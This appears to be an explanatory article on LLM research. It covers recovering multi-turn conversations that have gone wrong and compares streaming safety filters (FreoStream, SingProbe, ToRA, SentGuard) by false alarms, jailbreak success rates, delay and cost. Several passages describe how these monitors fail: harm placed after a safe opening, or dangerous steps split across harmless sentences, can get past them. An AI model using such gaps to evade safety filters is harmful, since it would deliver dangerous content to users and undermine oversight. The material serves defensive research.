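The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result. Chance may account for part of this figure. Each conversation had about six replies that could be replaced, and when the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Most replacements (58%) changed nothing, and 11% made the result worse. A reply's distance from the end made little difference, so an application can't simply delete the oldest or newest replies.

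*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that leaving out a model's past replies recovered part of the loss on maths problems. As with corrected facts, removing old text can help more than adding new text, but it may also discard something useful. According to The Decoder, the researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask for a summary of all their requests and paste it into a new chat. This keeps the requirements and drops the answers the model gave before it received them.

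Training can also reduce the problem. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the whole conversation. Accuracy improved, and the trained models remained more accurate than ordinary ones even when they were given the full conversation. The information still arrived in pieces, so at least part of the original failure came from how the models had learned to handle it.

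### Filters that check an answer as it appears

Many chat services use a safety filter in addition to the model's own refusal training. A filter that checks only finished answers has all the text, but by then the user may have read it. A streaming filter scores the answer while the model is writing and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Its judgment at each token can draw only on the text so far, so it can make two kinds of mistake:

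- It may stop a harmless answer with a sensitive opening. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a filter that blocks the word "overdose" in a text about preventing one.
- It may miss harm that begins after a safe opening, or notice it only after the user has read part of it.

FreoStream deals with the first mistake by adding a second check. When the streaming filter flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about whether the whole answer would be harmful and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The table shows results with GPT-4o as the protected model, using harmless requests that sound sensitive and harmful requests that are jailbreaks.

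| Filter | Parameters | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks every token | 0.6 billion | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, checks the finished answer | 0.6 billion | 17.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks every token | 8 billion | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream | 0.6 billion | 7.2% | 12.5% |

Missing text only partly explains false alarms. The filter that checked finished answers still blocked many harmless ones, and the larger streaming filter blocked fewer without having the rest of the text.

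Without FreoStream's second check, the refusal rate goes back up to 28.7%, so the check clearly matters. But this comparison removes the whole check, including the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether predicting the rest of the answer helps or whether any careful second review would do as well. The improvement against attacks comes from a change in how Wang and colleagues trained the first filter. With GPT-4o, the second check raised the attack success rate from 12.0% to 12.5%, presumably because it sometimes overruled a correct alarm.

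### Harm after a safe opening

Ordinary test sets are a poor measure of the second mistake, because most harmful answers in them are harmful from the start. A filter can do well on them by reacting to the user's question. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) therefore introduces a test in which some examples put harmless background or a disclaimer before the harmful part. The filter should flag nothing in the other examples, where the same kind of opening leads to a safe ending or a harmful question gets a proper refusal.

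SingProbe, the filter in that report, is a small probe that uses hidden states from three layers of the model writing the answer. It adds less than 0.5% to the time per token because the model has already computed those states. On this test and two others, its average AUROC for telling harmful tokens from safe ones was 0.948, compared with 0.899 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. It flagged only 0.01% of answers to ordinary questions about subjects such as maths and programming. Those subjects rarely sound dangerous, so this low rate is weak evidence of how SingProbe handles sensitive openings.

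The probe can also detect risk before any harm appears. Ant Group's researchers took 500 answers that were still safe, let the model continue each one eight times and had another model judge the results. About 2% of the continuations became harmful in the group with the lowest probe scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. If a filter stopped every answer in the highest group, most of the continuations it prevented (57%) would have been safe. A high score is more useful as a reason to check the next sentences closely.

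### Accuracy, delay and cost

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) directly compares three streaming filters. The paper's own filter, ToRA, reuses the writing model's parameters and its stored keys and values. To produce a safety score at each token, it runs the upper half of the layers a second time with small trained additions. Both runs use the same load of parameters from memory, and that loading takes most of the time when a model serves a single user.

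The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or 1% of a set of safe answers. They then measured how many of 813 harmful answers it caught and how many tokens passed between the start of the harm and the alarm:

| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, 5% setting | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Median delay, 5% setting | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
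| Other safe answers flagged, 5% setting | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Caught, 1% setting | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay, 1% setting | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Other safe answers flagged, 1% setting | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Time added per token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

ToRA is nearly as accurate as the separate filter model and uses a small fraction of the computation. Its lead over SingProbe is less certain. ToRA wrongly flagged 8.3% of safe answers from another source, compared with 4.8% for SingProbe, so it may catch more harmful answers partly because it flags more answers overall. SingProbe also did better on a test from its own developers. All these results come from replaying existing answers through one text-generating model with 0.6 billion parameters, instead of having the model write new ones.

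This comparison did not include FreoStream. Wang and colleagues did not measure its delay in tokens, only its total running time, which was close to that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both studies do use the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, FreoStream greatly reduces false alarms, while ToRA mainly reduces computation and delay.

False alarms matter because most answers are harmless. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 answers, ToRA at the 5% setting would stop about 84 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. At the 1% setting, it would stop about 60 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. A second check like FreoStream's could be worthwhile here because it would run only on the flagged answers.

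Some of the delay comes from training. Zibakhsh and colleagues also trained a version of ToRA without labels for where the harm begins. It had access to the same text at every token as the version trained with those labels. It caught 85.0% of harmful answers at the 5% setting, but with a median delay of 25 tokens.

### Holding back one sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give the filter more text by delaying what the user sees. Their system collects the model's output in a buffer and checks it one sentence at a time. The model keeps writing in the meantime:

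| Step | Model writes | Filter checks the answer up to | User has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sentence 1 | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| 2 | sentence 2 | sentence 1 | nothing yet |
| 3 | sentence 3 | sentence 2 | sentence 1 |
| 4 | sentence 4 | sentence 3 | sentences 1 and 2 |

A filter that checks every token might stop the answer "To kill the program, open the task manager" at "kill". SentGuard reads the whole sentence before deciding. If it recognises that a sentence is harmful, the user never receives that sentence.

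The checks add little delay because they overlap with the writing. In the researchers' simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add $16\times 36=576$ milliseconds. With the buffer, only the last check adds a delay, provided that writing a chunk takes longer than checking one. At 160 tokens per second, writing ten tokens takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes slightly faster than the filter checks, and the delay grows to about 103 milliseconds. The user also sees no text until the first chunk is complete, which takes half a second at 20 tokens per second.

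On average across five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream caught about 70% and wrongly flagged about 9%. But Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. A filter can reach 90.5% on this measure only if nearly all the harmful answers become harmful almost immediately, so we can learn little from this result about how well SentGuard catches harm that follows a long, safe opening.

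Waiting for the end of a sentence explains only part of SentGuard's result. When trained on finished answers alone, the filter caught 61.3% of the harmful answers in one test within two sentences. When unfinished answers were added to its training, it caught 88.7%. It checked whole sentences in both cases, so the improvement came from training on unfinished answers.

A buffer could also make a filter like ToRA safer. ToRA's median delay at the 5% setting is five tokens, so a ten-token buffer would hide the start of the harm in at least half of the cases ToRA catches. Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay at the 1% setting is 17 tokens, so the same buffer would be too short in most cases.

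A fixed-length buffer cannot catch every dangerous answer. The sentences in a set of instructions may each be harmless alone and dangerous only in combination. By the time a filter can detect the danger from the last sentence, the user has already received the others.
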